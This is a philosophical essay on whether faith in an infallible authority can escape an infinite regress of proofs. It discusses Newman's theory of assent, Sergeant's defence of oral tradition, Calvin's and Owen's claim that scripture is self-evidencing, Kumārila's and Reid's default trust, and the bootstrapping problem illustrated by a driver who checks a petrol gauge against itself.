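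Locke wrote in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that "our assent ought to be regulated by the grounds of probability." The stronger the evidence, the firmer the assent should be. He also made this the test of a lover of truth, who never holds a proposition with more assurance than its proofs warrant. Any surplus assurance, he said, must come from some affection other than the love of truth.

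Newman pointed out that Locke did not keep to his own rule that assent should be no stronger than the evidence. Locke also wrote that some propositions "border so near upon certainty" that people assent to them as firmly as if they were demonstrated, and he saw nothing wrong with that. But completely firm assent is stronger than the evidence if the evidence only comes near to certainty.

Newman's more radical claim was that assent has no degrees. An argument can make a conclusion more or less likely, but a person either accepts the conclusion as true or doesn't. To show that accepting a conclusion differs from seeing the force of an argument for it, he collected cases in which people do one without the other. People go on believing things long after they have forgotten the reasons. Sometimes a belief disappears while the reasons for it seem as good as ever. A mathematician who has checked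 a long and difficult proof may still withhold assent until others have confirmed it, though their agreement doesn't help him see the proof any better. People often admit that an argument is good as far as it goes but remain unmoved by it. Newman held that what looks like partial assent to a proposition is complete assent to a different one, that the first is probable. He also pointed out that people assent completely to many things that nobody can prove the way Euclid proved his theorems, such as that they will die and that Great Britain is an island. He thought that philosophers who allowed for an infinitesimal doubt about Great Britain being an island did not really feel that doubt.

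H. H. Price, a twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, examined the dispute in a lecture that the Gifford Archives publish as *Degrees of Assent*. He agreed with Newman that Locke had been inconsistent. But he pointed out that Newman's cases, taken alone, show only that people often believe unreasonably, which Locke never denied. They count against Locke's rule only if assent cannot have degrees, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Price thought assent plainly could have degrees. A man who is fairly confident that tomorrow will be fine can fill the tank of his car and look for his field-glasses while knowing that it may rain. Locke would say that this man has considerable confidence and Newman would say that he has some doubt, but both would be describing the same state of mind. On Newman's theory the man must either suspend judgement or commit himself without reserve, and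 Price concluded that Newman's view, not Locke's, deserved Newman's own phrase "theoretical and unreal". Newman had conceded that the inclination to assent grows with the probability. If that inclination guides what people plan and do, it is hard to distinguish from Locke's degrees of assent.

Even if Newman was right about assent, he had not answered Chillingworth. James Fitzjames Stephen, the lawyer who had written on Chillingworth in 1865, returned to the subject in *Fraser's Magazine* with an open letter to a Catholic reviewer. In *On certitude in religious assent*, Stephen (1872) asked whether it matters if a man is absolutely certain that a prisoner is very probably guilty, or assents with less than certainty to the prisoner's guilt. He thought the difference was one of language, and Chillingworth's rule holds under either description. Suppose the Church's infallibility is only very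 credible. A believer may then assent absolutely to the claim that God very probably revealed transubstantiation. To assent absolutely to transubstantiation itself, he must drop the words "very probably", and the theory that assent has no degrees does not explain when he may do that.

### Strands of a cable

Newman answered that a person may be certain when enough separate probabilities point the same way. Gage and Aquino quote a letter in which he compared such evidence to a cable. Each strand is too weak to bear the load, but together they may be as strong as an iron bar, and a man who refused to trust a sound cable because it wasn't a bar would be unreasonable. In the *Grammar* he used a comparison from Newton: a regular polygon drawn inside a circle gets closer to the circle as its sides become shorter and more numerous, but it never becomes the circle. Similarly, the evidence for a concrete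 fact comes arbitrarily close to the conclusion without ever logically guaranteeing it. Newman used the term "illative sense" for the trained judgement by which a person recognises that the evidence is sufficient, often without being able to put all of it into words. His examples came from physical science, literary disputes and the law courts.

One example was the trial of a man named Müller for a murder in a London railway carriage. The clergyman C. A. Row discussed it in *On Dr. Newman's Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent*, a paper to the Victoria Institute, a London society. Row was hostile to most of Newman's theory, but he accepted that four or five independent lines of proof can have the force of a demonstration when they support the same conclusion. To see why, suppose that each of five clues would point to an innocent man by coincidence one time in ten. If the clues are independent,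 all five will point to the same innocent man only once in 100,000. But if they all come from one dishonest witness, five clues are worth no more than one.

When Chillingworth spoke of ten thousand probables, he had in mind a series of dependent steps, where each new step adds a risk because every step has to hold. Each new strand in Newman's cable adds support instead. A Catholic can therefore use Newman's comparison to deny that the Church's infallibility is only very credible, since many motives of credibility might together make it practically certain. The comparison doesn't affect the rule that a doctrine resting on the Church's word alone can be no more credible than the Church's infallibility.

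Row also argued from his concession that if converging evidence excludes the alternatives, a person who assents without reserve stays within the evidence and obeys Locke's rule. If it doesn't exclude them, he said, unreserved assent is excessive, and the excess comes from party spirit or some other part of our moral nature. He compared Newman to someone who grants that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link but still expects it to carry what the strongest link could. Stephen used the same dilemma against the illative sense. He said that if the evidence rules out every supposition but one, ordinary reasoning is enough to establish the one that remains, and if it doesn't, no special faculty can supply what is missing.

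Interpreters disagree about how Newman would have answered. Price says that he emphatically rejected Locke's rule, while Gage and Aquino say that he accepted it and thought only that Locke had set the standard for certainty too high. Newman's own words fit a position between these. He wrote that nobody can rightly assent without sufficient grounds, and that people refuse to assent to a conclusion at all until they can assent to it altogether. This sets a threshold below which a person should withhold assent and above which he may assent completely. The rule is sensible for a jury but risky when a person builds one conclusion on another, because he ignores a small doubt at each step and the doubts add up. A hundred independent propositions, each 99 per cent probable, have only about a 37 per cent chance of all being true.

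It is also doubtful whether the combined evidence for an infallible Church is strong enough to justify certainty. In a note of 1880, Newman listed the main arguments in his proof of Christianity as prophecy, the agreement of the two covenants, and the courage of the early martyrs. He took the martyrs as witnesses to Catholicism, but Protestants claimed the same martyrs, and the other two arguments support Christianity in general. The case for Rome's infallibility therefore depends heavily on the one argument about what God could be expected to provide.

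### Certitudes that turn out to be false

Newman then raised an objection to his own view. Everyone has been certain of things that turned out to be false, and a false certitude feels like a true one while it lasts, so it is hard to see how anybody can trust the feeling. He answered with the example of a man walking by moonlight who sees a figure among the trees. The walker goes nearer until he is certain that it is a man, but it neither moves nor answers him. He comes right up to it, reaches out, and finds that it is a shadow thrown by the branches. Newman said that the first mistake was obviously no reason for the walker to distrust his second certitude.

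Newman was right about the walker. But the walker's second certitude deserves more trust than his first because he got better evidence by touching what he had only seen, even if the two certitudes felt the same. Someone who accepts a doctrine purely on the Church's authority has no comparable way to check it.

Row complained that on Newman's theory a man could be wrong a hundred times and still be absolutely certain the hundred and first time. He attributed such confidence to a lack of humility. This is slightly unfair, because Newman said that a person must take his past mistakes into account before he allows himself to be certain again, though he need not consider them further once he has done so. But a man whose certitudes have usually been wrong should rarely be certain of anything after properly taking this into account.

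Stephen went further and denied that there is any assignable connection between how firmly people hold a belief and whether it is true. Men had been ready to die for the belief that the pope was the Vicar of Christ and for the belief that he was Antichrist. If a shape in the mist might be a person or a bush, feeling sure that it is a person does not make it one. Stephen compared judging evidence by the strength of one's conviction to testing materials with a fingertip. A deal board, an oak plank and an eight-inch iron plate all resist the finger equally, though small shot will go through the board. He allowed that an experienced physician's unspoken judgement is good evidence, but only because people have observed that he is usually right. Newman could have agreed with much of this, since he required investigation and proof as well as the feeling. But he could not have said how a person tells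 from the inside that he has met this requirement, since he admitted that certitude has no "interior, immediate test" to distinguish it from its counterfeit.

Newman's substitute was the indefectibility of certitude. He held that real certitudes generally last, so anyone who loses a conviction proves that he was never certain. According to Newman, a Protestant who becomes a Catholic usually keeps the one thing he was certain of, such as the divinity of Christ, and gives up only opinions and prejudices, rather than exchanging one certitude for another. This is a perceptive account of some conversions, but it has two serious defects as a test. It can expose a false certitude only after the person has lost it, when he no longer needs the test. It also cannot expose a false belief that lasts a lifetime. Newman conceded that prejudice may be as permanent as certitude, and distinguished the two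 by whether the person had examined the grounds, but this again raises the question of whether he examined them well.

Cardinal Newman also compared the mind to a clock. Nobody gives up clocks because a badly regulated one strikes four when the sundial shows two. The owner sends it to the clockmaker, and afterwards he can rely on its bell, which stands for the sense of certitude. The philosopher Jay Newman (1978), in *Cardinal Newman on the Indefectibility of Certitude*, asked who the clockmaker is. The cardinal had made the illative sense the "sole and final" judge of reasoning about concrete facts, so a person it has misled must use it to find out how far he may still trust it. A second faculty to supervise the first would need a third, and so on without end. The illative sense would have to be reliable enough to recognise its own unreliability. The regress that Chillingworth found in the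 Church's claim therefore also arises within the believer's own mind. Jay Newman added that if an uneducated man must have his judgement adjusted by somebody else, the *Grammar* fails in its main purpose of showing that he can be certain of his religion without learned help.

The best reply to this draws on the cardinal's comparison, in which the owner knows that his clock is wrong because it differs from the sundial. People correct their judgement in the same way, by looking again, asking others and seeing whether their predictions come true. None of these checks is infallible, and a person still needs judgement to use them, but their errors need not coincide with his. This reply works well for the moonlit figure and Müller's jury, but a believer who applied it to the Church's infallibility would have to say what the independent check is.

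Gage and Aquino defend Newman by denying that he ever promised a guarantee. On their definitions, infallibilists hold that knowledge requires evidence that rules out every possibility of error, while fallibilists hold that weaker evidence can be enough. Some readers, such as Joe Milburn, have taken Newman for an infallibilist. Milburn thinks the illative sense was supposed to be an infallible process that produced "absolute proof". Gage and Aquino reply that this phrase occurs only once in the *Grammar*, and that courts and literary critics, whose work supplied Newman's examples, never have conclusive evidence. They also point out that the book tries to resolve the paradox that people assent unconditionally to what they cannot demonstrate, and that there would be no paradox if the evidence were conclusive. They quote a letter to William Froude in which Newman says that he applies the word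 "certain" to minds while Froude applies it to propositions, and that minds may be certain of conclusions that are uncertain in Froude's sense.

Their reading is convincing, and it makes Newman's first point against Chillingworth consistent with the rest of his book. It also brings Newman close to Chillingworth, since both then say that the evidence for an authority can be good enough to remove reasonable doubt without removing the possibility of error. They still differ about what a person should do if the evidence changes. Newman imagined that ethnologists, anatomists and antiquarians had all proved that there were several races of men, descended from apes, while he believed on full consideration that God had declared Adam the first man. He said that he would be patient, look for better days and keep his certitude, though he added that the case was impossible because scientific discovery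 cannot really contradict revelation. Gage and Aquino take indefectibility to mean only that a person who is certain does not expect to change his mind, but in this example Newman says that he would not change it. Stephen gave the example of a husband who has never doubted his wife's fidelity but then finds her love letters to another man. The husband would have to doubt it then, and Stephen thought that if he had resolved never to do so, he would be clinging to his own fancies rather than believing in his wife.

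## Can the demand for proof stop at something that needs no proof?

Chillingworth held that the series of proofs could end only in something "evident of itself", and added that Catholic writers did not even claim to have reached such a thing. In 1665 the English Catholic priest John Sergeant did claim it. In *Sure-Footing in Christianity*, published under the initials I. S., he argued that the Catholic rule of faith was a self-evident principle. Followers of the Protestant reformer John Calvin already made a similar claim for scripture. Philosophers in India, and later in Scotland and America, stopped the regress at a different place. On their view, called default trust, a person may believe a source without first proving it reliable, and has to look further only when he finds some reason for doubt.

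### Sergeant's self-evident tradition

Sergeant thought that religious disputes never ended because people argued about conclusions before agreeing on a first principle. One side could catch the other in a contradiction, but that only discredited an author and did not refute the doctrine. He also held that nothing can be more certain to us than the ground it rests on, which amounts to Chillingworth's rule about proportion. Chillingworth had used the rule to lower the degree of assent that a Church may ask for. Sergeant assumed that faith must be infallible, so he used the same rule to argue that faith needs an infallible ground.

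He found this ground in oral and practical tradition, the handing down of the faith from parents to children by word and example. *That the properties of a rule of faith*, a section of John Tillotson's reply to him, summarises how this was supposed to work. Children first hear sounds, then get dim notions of God, heaven and hell. They learn to say grace and to kneel, and later the Creed and the Ten Commandments, and they see their elders living by them. The teaching passes on from month to month, with no leap between centuries in which it might get lost.

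According to Sergeant, the doctrine could change in only two ways. A generation might misunderstand what its parents had taught, or it might knowingly agree to teach its children something else. He thought the first impossible because tradition relies on eyes and ears, not on learning or clever reasoning, and people in every age could remember their own names and what they did every day. A jury of plain countrymen, he said, would condemn a man because six witnesses saw him commit a crime, but not because a thousand people judged that he had. He thought the second impossible because a whole Church could not conspire to deceive its children about a fact that everyone knew. Uneducated people are sure that Queen Elizabeth existed, though they know of her only through tradition.

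Sergeant added a proof from motives, which Tillotson quotes in *Mr. S.'s demonstration a priori*. He argued that the apostles had settled the doctrine among great numbers of people in many countries, who believed that keeping it led to heaven and deserting it to damnation. Such great hopes and fears cause people to act, and anyone can teach their children what they have learned. So, he concluded, a large body of believers in each age must have gone on teaching what they had received, as surely as any working cause produces its effect.

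This is a good argument about Queen Elizabeth, whose reign a large and scattered population could hardly forget or invent. It is much weaker for doctrines, because they can also change when parents, without noticing, explain a belief a little differently from how they heard it. Tillotson pointed out that such variations would be passed on and would grow. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of handing on a particular doctrine unaltered, the doctrine would have about a 55 per cent chance of surviving sixty generations unchanged. Many separate lines of teachers could correct one another's slips, but only if someone compared the lines, which a child who learns from his parents cannot do.

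### Tillotson's reply

Tillotson, a future archbishop of Canterbury, answered Sergeant in *The Rule of Faith* (1666), to which Edward Stillingfleet, another of Sergeant's targets, added a shorter reply. Tillotson remarked that Sergeant's principle could not be self-evident, since Sergeant tried to demonstrate it. That doesn't quite follow, because a person can prove something that was already obvious. But Sergeant's proof depends on claims about what scattered populations remember and what moves them to act, and someone can understand the claim that tradition never fails and still want to know whether it is true.

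Tillotson's main objection was that the demonstration proved too much. If hope of heaven and fear of hell necessarily keep Christians to the doctrine, no Christian could ever have become a heretic. Nor could any Christian live wickedly, since the same hopes and fears apply to conduct. Sergeant had allowed for a few exceptions, and claimed that more people in history had failed to have children than had failed in their faith. Tillotson replied that no nation had ever given up having children, whereas Nubia had given up Christianity within the previous 150 years for want of ministers. In the fourth century most of the Church had accepted Arianism, the doctrine that Christ was a created being. Saint Jerome wrote that the whole world groaned to find itself Arian, and in one passage he could name only three eminent men who had held out.

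Sergeant could answer that he needed only a large body of faithful teachers in each age, not a majority. But then an inquirer would have to find out which body that was. The Greek churches also said they taught what their fathers had taught them, and they disagreed with Rome. Tillotson granted that if every generation had followed the rule, the present doctrine would be the same as the apostles'. But whether every generation had followed it is a historical question that people have to settle with the ordinary evidence Sergeant wanted to do without.

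*The second answer to his demonstration* adds that Christ's own disciples often misunderstood him, though no parent could be a better teacher. Tillotson also noticed an inconsistency in Sergeant's case. Sergeant had based tradition on the senses because he thought human reason unsteady and human morals corrupt. Yet he also relied on hopes and fears about the next life, which cannot be seen or heard. They can move a person only through his reason and will, which Sergeant had set aside as unreliable.

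Tillotson then attacked the demand that had led Sergeant to look for such a foundation. Sergeant held that a thoughtful person's mind could not rest as long as he could still ask "Might it not be otherwise?" In *That Scripture is a sufficient rule to the unlearned*, Tillotson asked whether Sergeant was sure that America existed. Sergeant could not prove it to anyone without taking him there. All the travellers might be liars, and the merchants might have fetched their goods from somewhere else. All the people of France might die that night, and the sun might not rise in the morning. None of these involves a contradiction, yet nobody in his wits doubts America because of them. Tillotson wrote that a "bare possibility" is "no just cause of doubting".

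Tillotson showed that Sergeant's own allies had said the same. The dialogues published under Rushworth's name, which he took to be the first defence of the theory of oral tradition, observed that merchants, soldiers and farmers stake their livelihoods on less than certainty. Thomas White, another defender of the theory, thought a merchant silly if he refused a venture with odds of a hundred to one in his favour. Hugh Cressy, a convert to Catholicism, had gone further and wished that his side would drop the word "infallibility". He found it in no council, and he admitted that Chillingworth had fought against it "with too great success". After other Catholics took offence, Cressy explained that he had meant success against Chillingworth's own soul. Tillotson compared this to saying that Pompey fought Caesar with too much success and then explaining that Caesar won.

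Cressy also tried to keep the word "infallibility" by distinguishing degrees of it, the lowest being about as much assurance as a farmer has of next year's harvest. Tillotson answered that infallibility can cover more subjects or fewer but cannot come in degrees, because nobody can be further from the possibility of error than someone who cannot err. He was right about this. A farmer's assurance is only moral certainty, so by counting it as infallibility, Cressy had given up the stronger certainty about the Church that Knott had demanded.

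The reply about America also has a limit, because it removes only doubts that rest on the mere possibility of error. In 1666 no traveller's report had given anyone a reason to doubt that America existed. People who question an infallible Church or an inspired book can usually point to other churches and books that make the same claims, and these are actual reasons for doubt. Tillotson showed that religious belief does not need a foundation that excludes all error, but he still had to produce evidence for scripture comparable to the evidence for America. Sergeant did not give way. According to the title page of his next book, *Faith Vindicated from Possibility of Falshood* (1667), denying infallible authority makes faith uncertain.

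### Scripture as its own evidence

Many Protestants agreed with Sergeant that faith needed more than probable evidence. In *The Testimony of the Spirit Necessary to Give Full Authority to Scripture*, the seventh chapter of his *Institutes*, Calvin asked what would become of anxious consciences if God's promises rested only on human judgement. His opponents said that people could know which books came from God only because the Church had decided it. Calvin replied that Scripture shows its truth as clearly as black and white things show their colour, or sweet and bitter things their taste. He added that the Church had grown from the teaching of the prophets and apostles, so their teaching must have been certain before there was a Church to approve it.

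Calvin's word for this was the Greek *autopistos*, "credible of itself". Van den Belt (2006), in *Autopistia*, found it only eleven times in Calvin's works. In one of the earliest, from 1543, Calvin wrote that first principles must have this property and that it requires the greatest clarity. He took the term from Greek philosophy and did not use it in the *Institutes* until the final edition of 1559. Van den Belt sees a tension there between three of Calvin's claims about scripture: that its own majesty shows it comes from God, that arguments can prove this to opponents, and that no one is fully assured of it without the inward testimony of the Holy Spirit.

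The last of these makes Calvin's claim different from ordinary self-evidence, because he did not think that everyone who understood the Bible would see that God was its author. He thought his arguments could silence scoffers but would not give them faith, and that God reserved true understanding for his elect. He was describing something closer to a sense, which some people have and others lack. Bernhardinus De Moor's *The Authority of Scripture and the Testimony of the Church*, an eighteenth-century work in the same tradition, defends the idea by comparison with a blind man, who does not see the sun's rays even though they go everywhere.

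The comparison is partly fair, because if some people do perceive God's authorship, other people's failure to perceive it does not show that the first group is mistaken. But a blind man has good evidence that others can see. He can hand an object to two strangers, ask each what colour it is while the other is out of hearing, and find that they agree. Someone who does not perceive God's authorship has no such evidence that readers of scripture do. Catholics accept Tobit and the books of Maccabees as inspired, and Calvin's followers do not. Sincere readers who claimed the help of the Spirit have also disagreed about what the Bible teaches. A believer may answer that only some of these readers truly had the Spirit. He then needs a way to tell which readers did, and each party will name its own members.

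Cardinal Bellarmine, in a passage that De Moor quotes, objected that the Koran also states that God sent it from heaven, yet Christians do not believe it on that account. The Reformed writers relied on marks of God that they found throughout the Bible, rather than on its statements about itself, and they could reply that the Koran lacked these marks. A Muslim reader will say that he finds such marks in the Koran and not in the Bible. Each can attribute the other's judgement to blindness, and neither explanation helps an onlooker choose between them.

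John Owen, an English Puritan theologian, gave the boldest version of the claim in *Of the Divine Originall, Authority, Self-Evidencing Light, and Power of the Scriptures* (1659), about twenty years after Chillingworth had rested the authority of the Bible on universal tradition. Owen rested it on the Bible's own evidence, and not on tradition, the Church or anything else outside the book. He thought probable arguments might help to answer objections, but that they produced only a firm opinion and could form no part of the foundation of faith. He held that all who came upon the scriptures were obliged to accept them on their own evidence, under pain of damnation.

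Owen argued that the heavens reveal their maker to any rational creature who considers them, without miracles or a Church to certify them, and that conscience needs no witness to prove that it speaks for God. He drew the general principle that whatever God has appointed to reveal himself carries undeniable evidence that it comes from him. Since God has magnified his word above these lesser means, Owen thought it would be very strange if the word alone needed someone to vouch for it.

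If this principle is true, we can learn from it what a revelation would be like, but not which book is one. It can even be used against Owen. Suppose an attentive and honest reader finds no undeniable evidence of God in the Bible. By Owen's principle, either the Bible is not God's revelation or something is wrong with the reader. Owen had to conclude that something was wrong with every such reader, and he could do so confidently only because he was already sure that the Bible was God's revelation.

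### Can anything prove the highest authority?

Defenders of scripture also had an argument that did not depend on what anyone perceives in it. De Moor wrote that first principles cannot be demonstrated from elsewhere, so if scripture's authority had to be proved that way, scripture would not be the ultimate principle of faith. Confessional Bibliology, a present-day website that defends the doctrine, argues that whatever finally authenticates a supposed supreme authority ranks above it. On this reasoning, the demand for outside proof would be contradictory, because meeting it would show that the supreme authority was not supreme.

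The argument assumes that whatever gives me my reason for accepting an authority must rank above that authority. This is false in ordinary cases. Suppose a footman shows a visitor to a palace which man in the room is the king. The visitor's knowledge depends on the footman, but the king's power does not, and the footman still ranks below the king. De Moor himself recalled that John the Baptist came before Christ and bore witness to him, yet Christians do not conclude that John was the greater.

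Bellarmine had drawn the necessary distinction between two foundations of faith in a second passage that De Moor quotes. He accepted that the first foundation was God's word, given through the prophets and apostles, which makes a doctrine true and binding. The Church's testimony was a secondary foundation, needed because people do not otherwise know with certainty what God has revealed. Even Whitaker, the Cambridge Calvinist who had argued with Bellarmine, gladly received the Church's testimony, though Standard Sacred Text's *William Whitaker, 1547-1595, on Scripture's Authority* (2022) quotes him as adding that there was a far more certain testimony.

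Owen's opponents said that scripture has authority in itself but not with respect to us until someone testifies to it. Owen rejected this distinction because he held that authority is always a relation. He argued that scripture has no authority at all if it has none over us, just as a king has none without subjects and a minister has none without a flock. He added that if scripture's authority over us began only with the Church's testimony, nobody could have sinned by disobeying it before the Church had spoken.

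This shows that a law can bind people before anybody has certified it to them, but not that they can know of the law without evidence. A traveller who crosses a border is subject to the new country's laws at once, but he may have to ask a policeman what they are. Owen also argued that God could never reveal himself if every means he used first needed something else to vouch for it. That would follow if every means of knowledge needed another to certify it, but not from the more modest claim that this particular book needs some evidence in its favour.

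So the highest-authority argument confuses the source of a truth with the source of our knowledge of it, but there is a sound worry behind it. Suppose a man accepts scripture only because the Church vouches for it, and then reads a passage that seems to condemn the Church. If he decides that the Church is unreliable, he loses his reason for believing the passage. In practice the Church can never lose such a dispute, whatever its official rank, and the Reformers had good reason to object to that. But the difficulty comes from relying on one witness for everything. A man who accepts the same book on the evidence of manuscripts, historians and several rival churches can use it against any one of them. Calvin allowed for something like this when he explained Augustine's remark that Augustine would not have believed the gospel unless the authority of the Catholic Church had moved him. Calvin said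 that the Church may bring an outsider to the gospel, though the outsider's certainty will later rest on something else.

### Trust until something goes wrong

In the seventh century, the Indian philosopher Kumārila Bhaṭṭa gave a more general answer to the regress in his *Ślokavārttika*. He was the leading philosopher of Mīmāṃsā, a Hindu school that studied the Vedas, the ancient scriptures whose commands about ritual it regarded as the only source of knowledge about religious duty. He used "cognition" to mean any mental event in which something appears to be the case, whether a person sees it, infers it or understands it from someone's words. Kumārila held that cognitions are valid in themselves and become invalid only because of something else.

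Kumārila argued for this by supposing the opposite. If a person could not rely on a cognition until he had confirmed that its causes were sound, he would need a second cognition to confirm it, a third to confirm the second, and so on, and he could never rely on any of them. An opponent might say that the series stops at a later cognition that is valid by itself. Kumārila asked why the first cognition could not be valid by itself if a later one could.

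A cognition loses its validity if a later cognition contradicts it or if its cause proves faulty. A man who sees silver on the beach may walk up and find that it is a shell, and a man who sees a white conch as yellow may learn that he has jaundice. Someone who has looked for such contradictions and faults and found none need not keep looking. Kumārila thought that three or four cognitions were enough to settle any real doubt. According to a verse ascribed to him, a man who imagines objections that have not arisen will come to ruin in all his dealings. Tillotson made the same point about America a thousand years later.

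Commentators have disagreed about what "valid" means here. It cannot mean "true", since the man on the beach was wrong about the silver from the start. Pārthasārathi Miśra, a later member of the school, took Kumārila to mean that we are initially entitled to believe every cognition, though we may later lose that entitlement. On that reading the doctrine is plausible, because everyone who checks anything has to rely on some perception or memory that he hasn't checked.

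Kumārila's application of this principle to the Veda was more ambitious. Statements mislead us, he said, because the speaker is ignorant or dishonest. He held that the Veda had no author, human or divine. Teachers had always recited it to pupils, and no one remembered anybody composing it. So it could not contain a speaker's faults. Nor could experience contradict it, because it dealt with matters the senses cannot reach, such as which sacrifice leads to heaven. He concluded that what people learned from the Veda could never lose its original validity.

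Getting from default trust to an infallible text requires the further claim that the Veda has no author. This is a surprising historical claim, and it needs evidence. People do not infer that many old songs and proverbs had no author just because nobody remembers who composed them. Philosophers of the rival Nyāya school also objected that a statement is trustworthy because its speaker is knowledgeable and honest, so a text without a speaker would lack these merits as well as a speaker's faults.

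Another difficulty is that some false statements can never be defeated. If a man thinks he saw silver on the beach, a walk along it could show him that it was a shell, so his claim gains some support if it survives the walk. Nobody can check a statement about the results of sacrifice in the next life, so it would survive even if it were false. Kumārila could reply that a valid cognition needs no support from surviving a test, and on his theory this is correct. But then a rival scripture's statements about the next life begin with the same claim on belief, and when two scriptures conflict, the default gives no reason to prefer either. Kumārila preferred the Veda because Buddhist and Jain scriptures had human authors, but this reason depends on the disputed historical claim that the Veda had none.

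Kumārila severely criticised authorities other than his own. Buddhists said that the Buddha was omniscient, and Kumārila asked how the people who met him could have known it. They would have needed to know everything he knew to see that he had left nothing out. The Buddhists would therefore have to suppose many other omniscient beings in order to recognise one. This comes very close to Chillingworth's regress, and Kumārila plainly did not think that believing what people are told by default was enough to answer it.

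### Reid and Burge on testimony

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid defended trusting testimony by default. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) he described two tendencies that he believed God had given us. One is a tendency to speak the truth, which even great liars follow most of the time. The other, which he called the principle of credulity, is a tendency to believe what others tell us. He argued that we do not learn to trust people by observing that they are usually right, because children believe almost everything at first and become more careful with experience. If trust came from observation, children would start out as the most suspicious of us and grow more trusting. Children also need to trust their parents in order to learn a language, which they need before they can ask for proof that their parents are reliable.

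Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, reached a similar conclusion in his article "Content Preservation" (1993) without relying on God's design or on how children behave. He argued that a person is entitled to accept what others present to him as true, provided he understands it and has no stronger reasons to reject it. His reason was that a message that makes sense is a sign of a rational source, and a rational source normally aims at truth. Burge compared testimony to memory in a long proof. A mathematician at the twentieth line uses the result of the third without adding the premise that his memory is reliable. Memory keeps the result available to him, and Burge thought testimony makes one person's knowledge available to another in the same way.

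Reid's argument shows that trust comes first in a child's life. Someone could accept this and say that an adult must still justify the trust he has kept. Burge's argument addresses that objection, because he held that a person may have an entitlement without being able to state it or even understand it. It also fits Xavier's converts, whom Chillingworth refused to call pagans although they had only one man's word for their faith. They were entitled to believe a man who seemed honest and good to them. But Burge did not think entitlement was enough for knowledge. If the speaker has no good grounds, the hearer may be blameless and still not know.

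Neither philosopher made the default unconditional. Reid said that as reason matures, it learns to suspect some testimony and reject some. Burge allowed stronger contrary reasons to override the default. Other philosophers think even this is too generous, including Elizabeth Fricker, who has argued that a hearer must always watch a speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, and may not believe something just because nobody has yet discredited it. This disagreement matters a good deal more for strangers and newspapers than for infallible authorities, because even the generous version does not cover such authorities.

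Suppose a stranger tells the traveller that the bridge outside the town is down. He may believe this by default, but if he then sees carts crossing the bridge, he should give the belief up. Now suppose the townspeople's adviser tells him the same thing, and he believes she cannot err about bridges. If he sees the carts, he should conclude that something is wrong with his eyes or that he has misunderstood her. Belief in her infallibility is therefore not just a stronger form of default trust, because it would require him to explain contrary evidence away, while default trust entitles him to a belief only on the condition that he will drop it when the evidence turns against it.

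The townspeople might say that he should accept the adviser's infallibility by default, as he would accept a report about a bridge, since it is also something people have told him. But he has always had reason to doubt a claim like that, because everyone he has met makes mistakes. If the next town also has an adviser who is said to be infallible, and the two contradict each other, he knows that at least one of them is not infallible, and he has heard the same assurances about both. A child who grows up in the town may properly believe in the adviser until he learns of the other one. After that he needs a reason for preferring his own that the children of the next town could not give just as well for theirs.

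## Can a source vouch for itself?

We could ask the adviser herself for such a reason, but a fraud would give the same answer. Thomas Reid defended trusting other people by default, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he thought that using reason to prove that reason is reliable was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest.

The same mistake is harder to notice when the townspeople cite her perfect record but compiled it by taking her word for which of her answers were true.

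### Knowing that a source is reliable

Chillingworth's regress depends on the premise that a person can know something infallibly by some means only if he knows infallibly that the means is infallible. In 2002 the philosopher Stewart Cohen discussed a milder premise of the same form, that a source can give a person knowledge only if he knows that the source is reliable. This premise allows for some error, since a reliable source need only be usually right. It applies to eyesight and memory as much as to churches.

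The premise is plausible. If a man has no idea whether an old thermometer works, he doesn't seem to know the temperature by reading it, even if it happens to be accurate. But Cohen's wording would let him learn the temperature and learn that the thermometer is reliable at the same time, each with the help of the other. A stricter version requires him to know first that it is reliable. Jackson argues in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge* that the real issue is which knowledge comes first, and that Cohen was wrong to focus on whether people know their faculties to be reliable.

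If a person can find out that a source is reliable only by first knowing that some of its answers are true, the stricter version leads to the sceptical conclusion that nobody knows anything. This circle is the "wheel" that Sextus Empiricus described. Turning to a second source doesn't help, because the person must first know that it is reliable too. People have only a few kinds of source, such as the senses, memory, reasoning and other people, so before long they have to go back to one they have already used.

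Most philosophers would rather reject the premise than accept that. They can say that a child knows by sight that a dog is in the garden long before she knows anything about how reliable her sight is. Cohen called this "basic knowledge". Once people have enough of it, they can study eyes and light and learn that sight is reliable. But Cohen objected that if people can have basic knowledge, they can also learn that their sources are reliable with almost no effort, and he thought such knowledge could not be that easy to get.

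### The driver and her gauge

The best-known example of such effortless knowledge comes from a paper that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out the steps. A driver called Roxanne has a petrol gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has no evidence either way. One morning she looks at it and reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
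3. So the gauge is right this time.

The next day the gauge reads "half", so she believes that the tank is half full and notes that the gauge was right again. After a hundred days her notebook lists a hundred correct readings, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable. She has never checked it with a dipstick or against the amount of petrol she bought. Philosophers call this reasoning "bootstrapping", after the idea of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps.

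Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge and generalising from many cases are all reliable, so a reliabilist seems forced to say that her conclusion is justified. Vogel took this as a refutation of reliabilism. But Cohen found that other theories have the same problem if they let people rely on a source before having any reason to think it reliable. Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by saying that beliefs become knowledge together, once they fit into a coherent system. James Van Cleve pointed out that Roxanne could go through the same steps on that theory, except that she would gain all the knowledge at the end instead of along the way.

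The fault does not lie in generalising from a hundred cases either. Titelbaum imagines that Roxanne somehow knows her gauge is either always right or always wrong. She could then reach her conclusion from a single reading on the first morning.

Her notebook would show a perfect score for any gauge at all. If the needle had stuck at "full" years ago, she would record a hundred successes. Even a good gauge that is right 95 times in 100 should make about five mistakes in a hundred readings, and she would record none of them. Bayes' rule shows why the notebook is useless. To update the odds that a gauge is good after a test, we multiply them by the chance of that result from a good gauge divided by the chance of it from a bad one. Roxanne was certain to get a perfect score in either case, so this ratio is one, and a hundred days of readings leave the odds unchanged.

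It would be different if Roxanne checked the gauge against a dipstick. Suppose that a good gauge always agrees with the dipstick and a bad one agrees by luck one time in five. A bad gauge would then have about a one in ten million chance of agreeing ten times in a row. If Roxanne began with even odds that the gauge was good, ten agreements in a row would raise those odds to about ten million to one.

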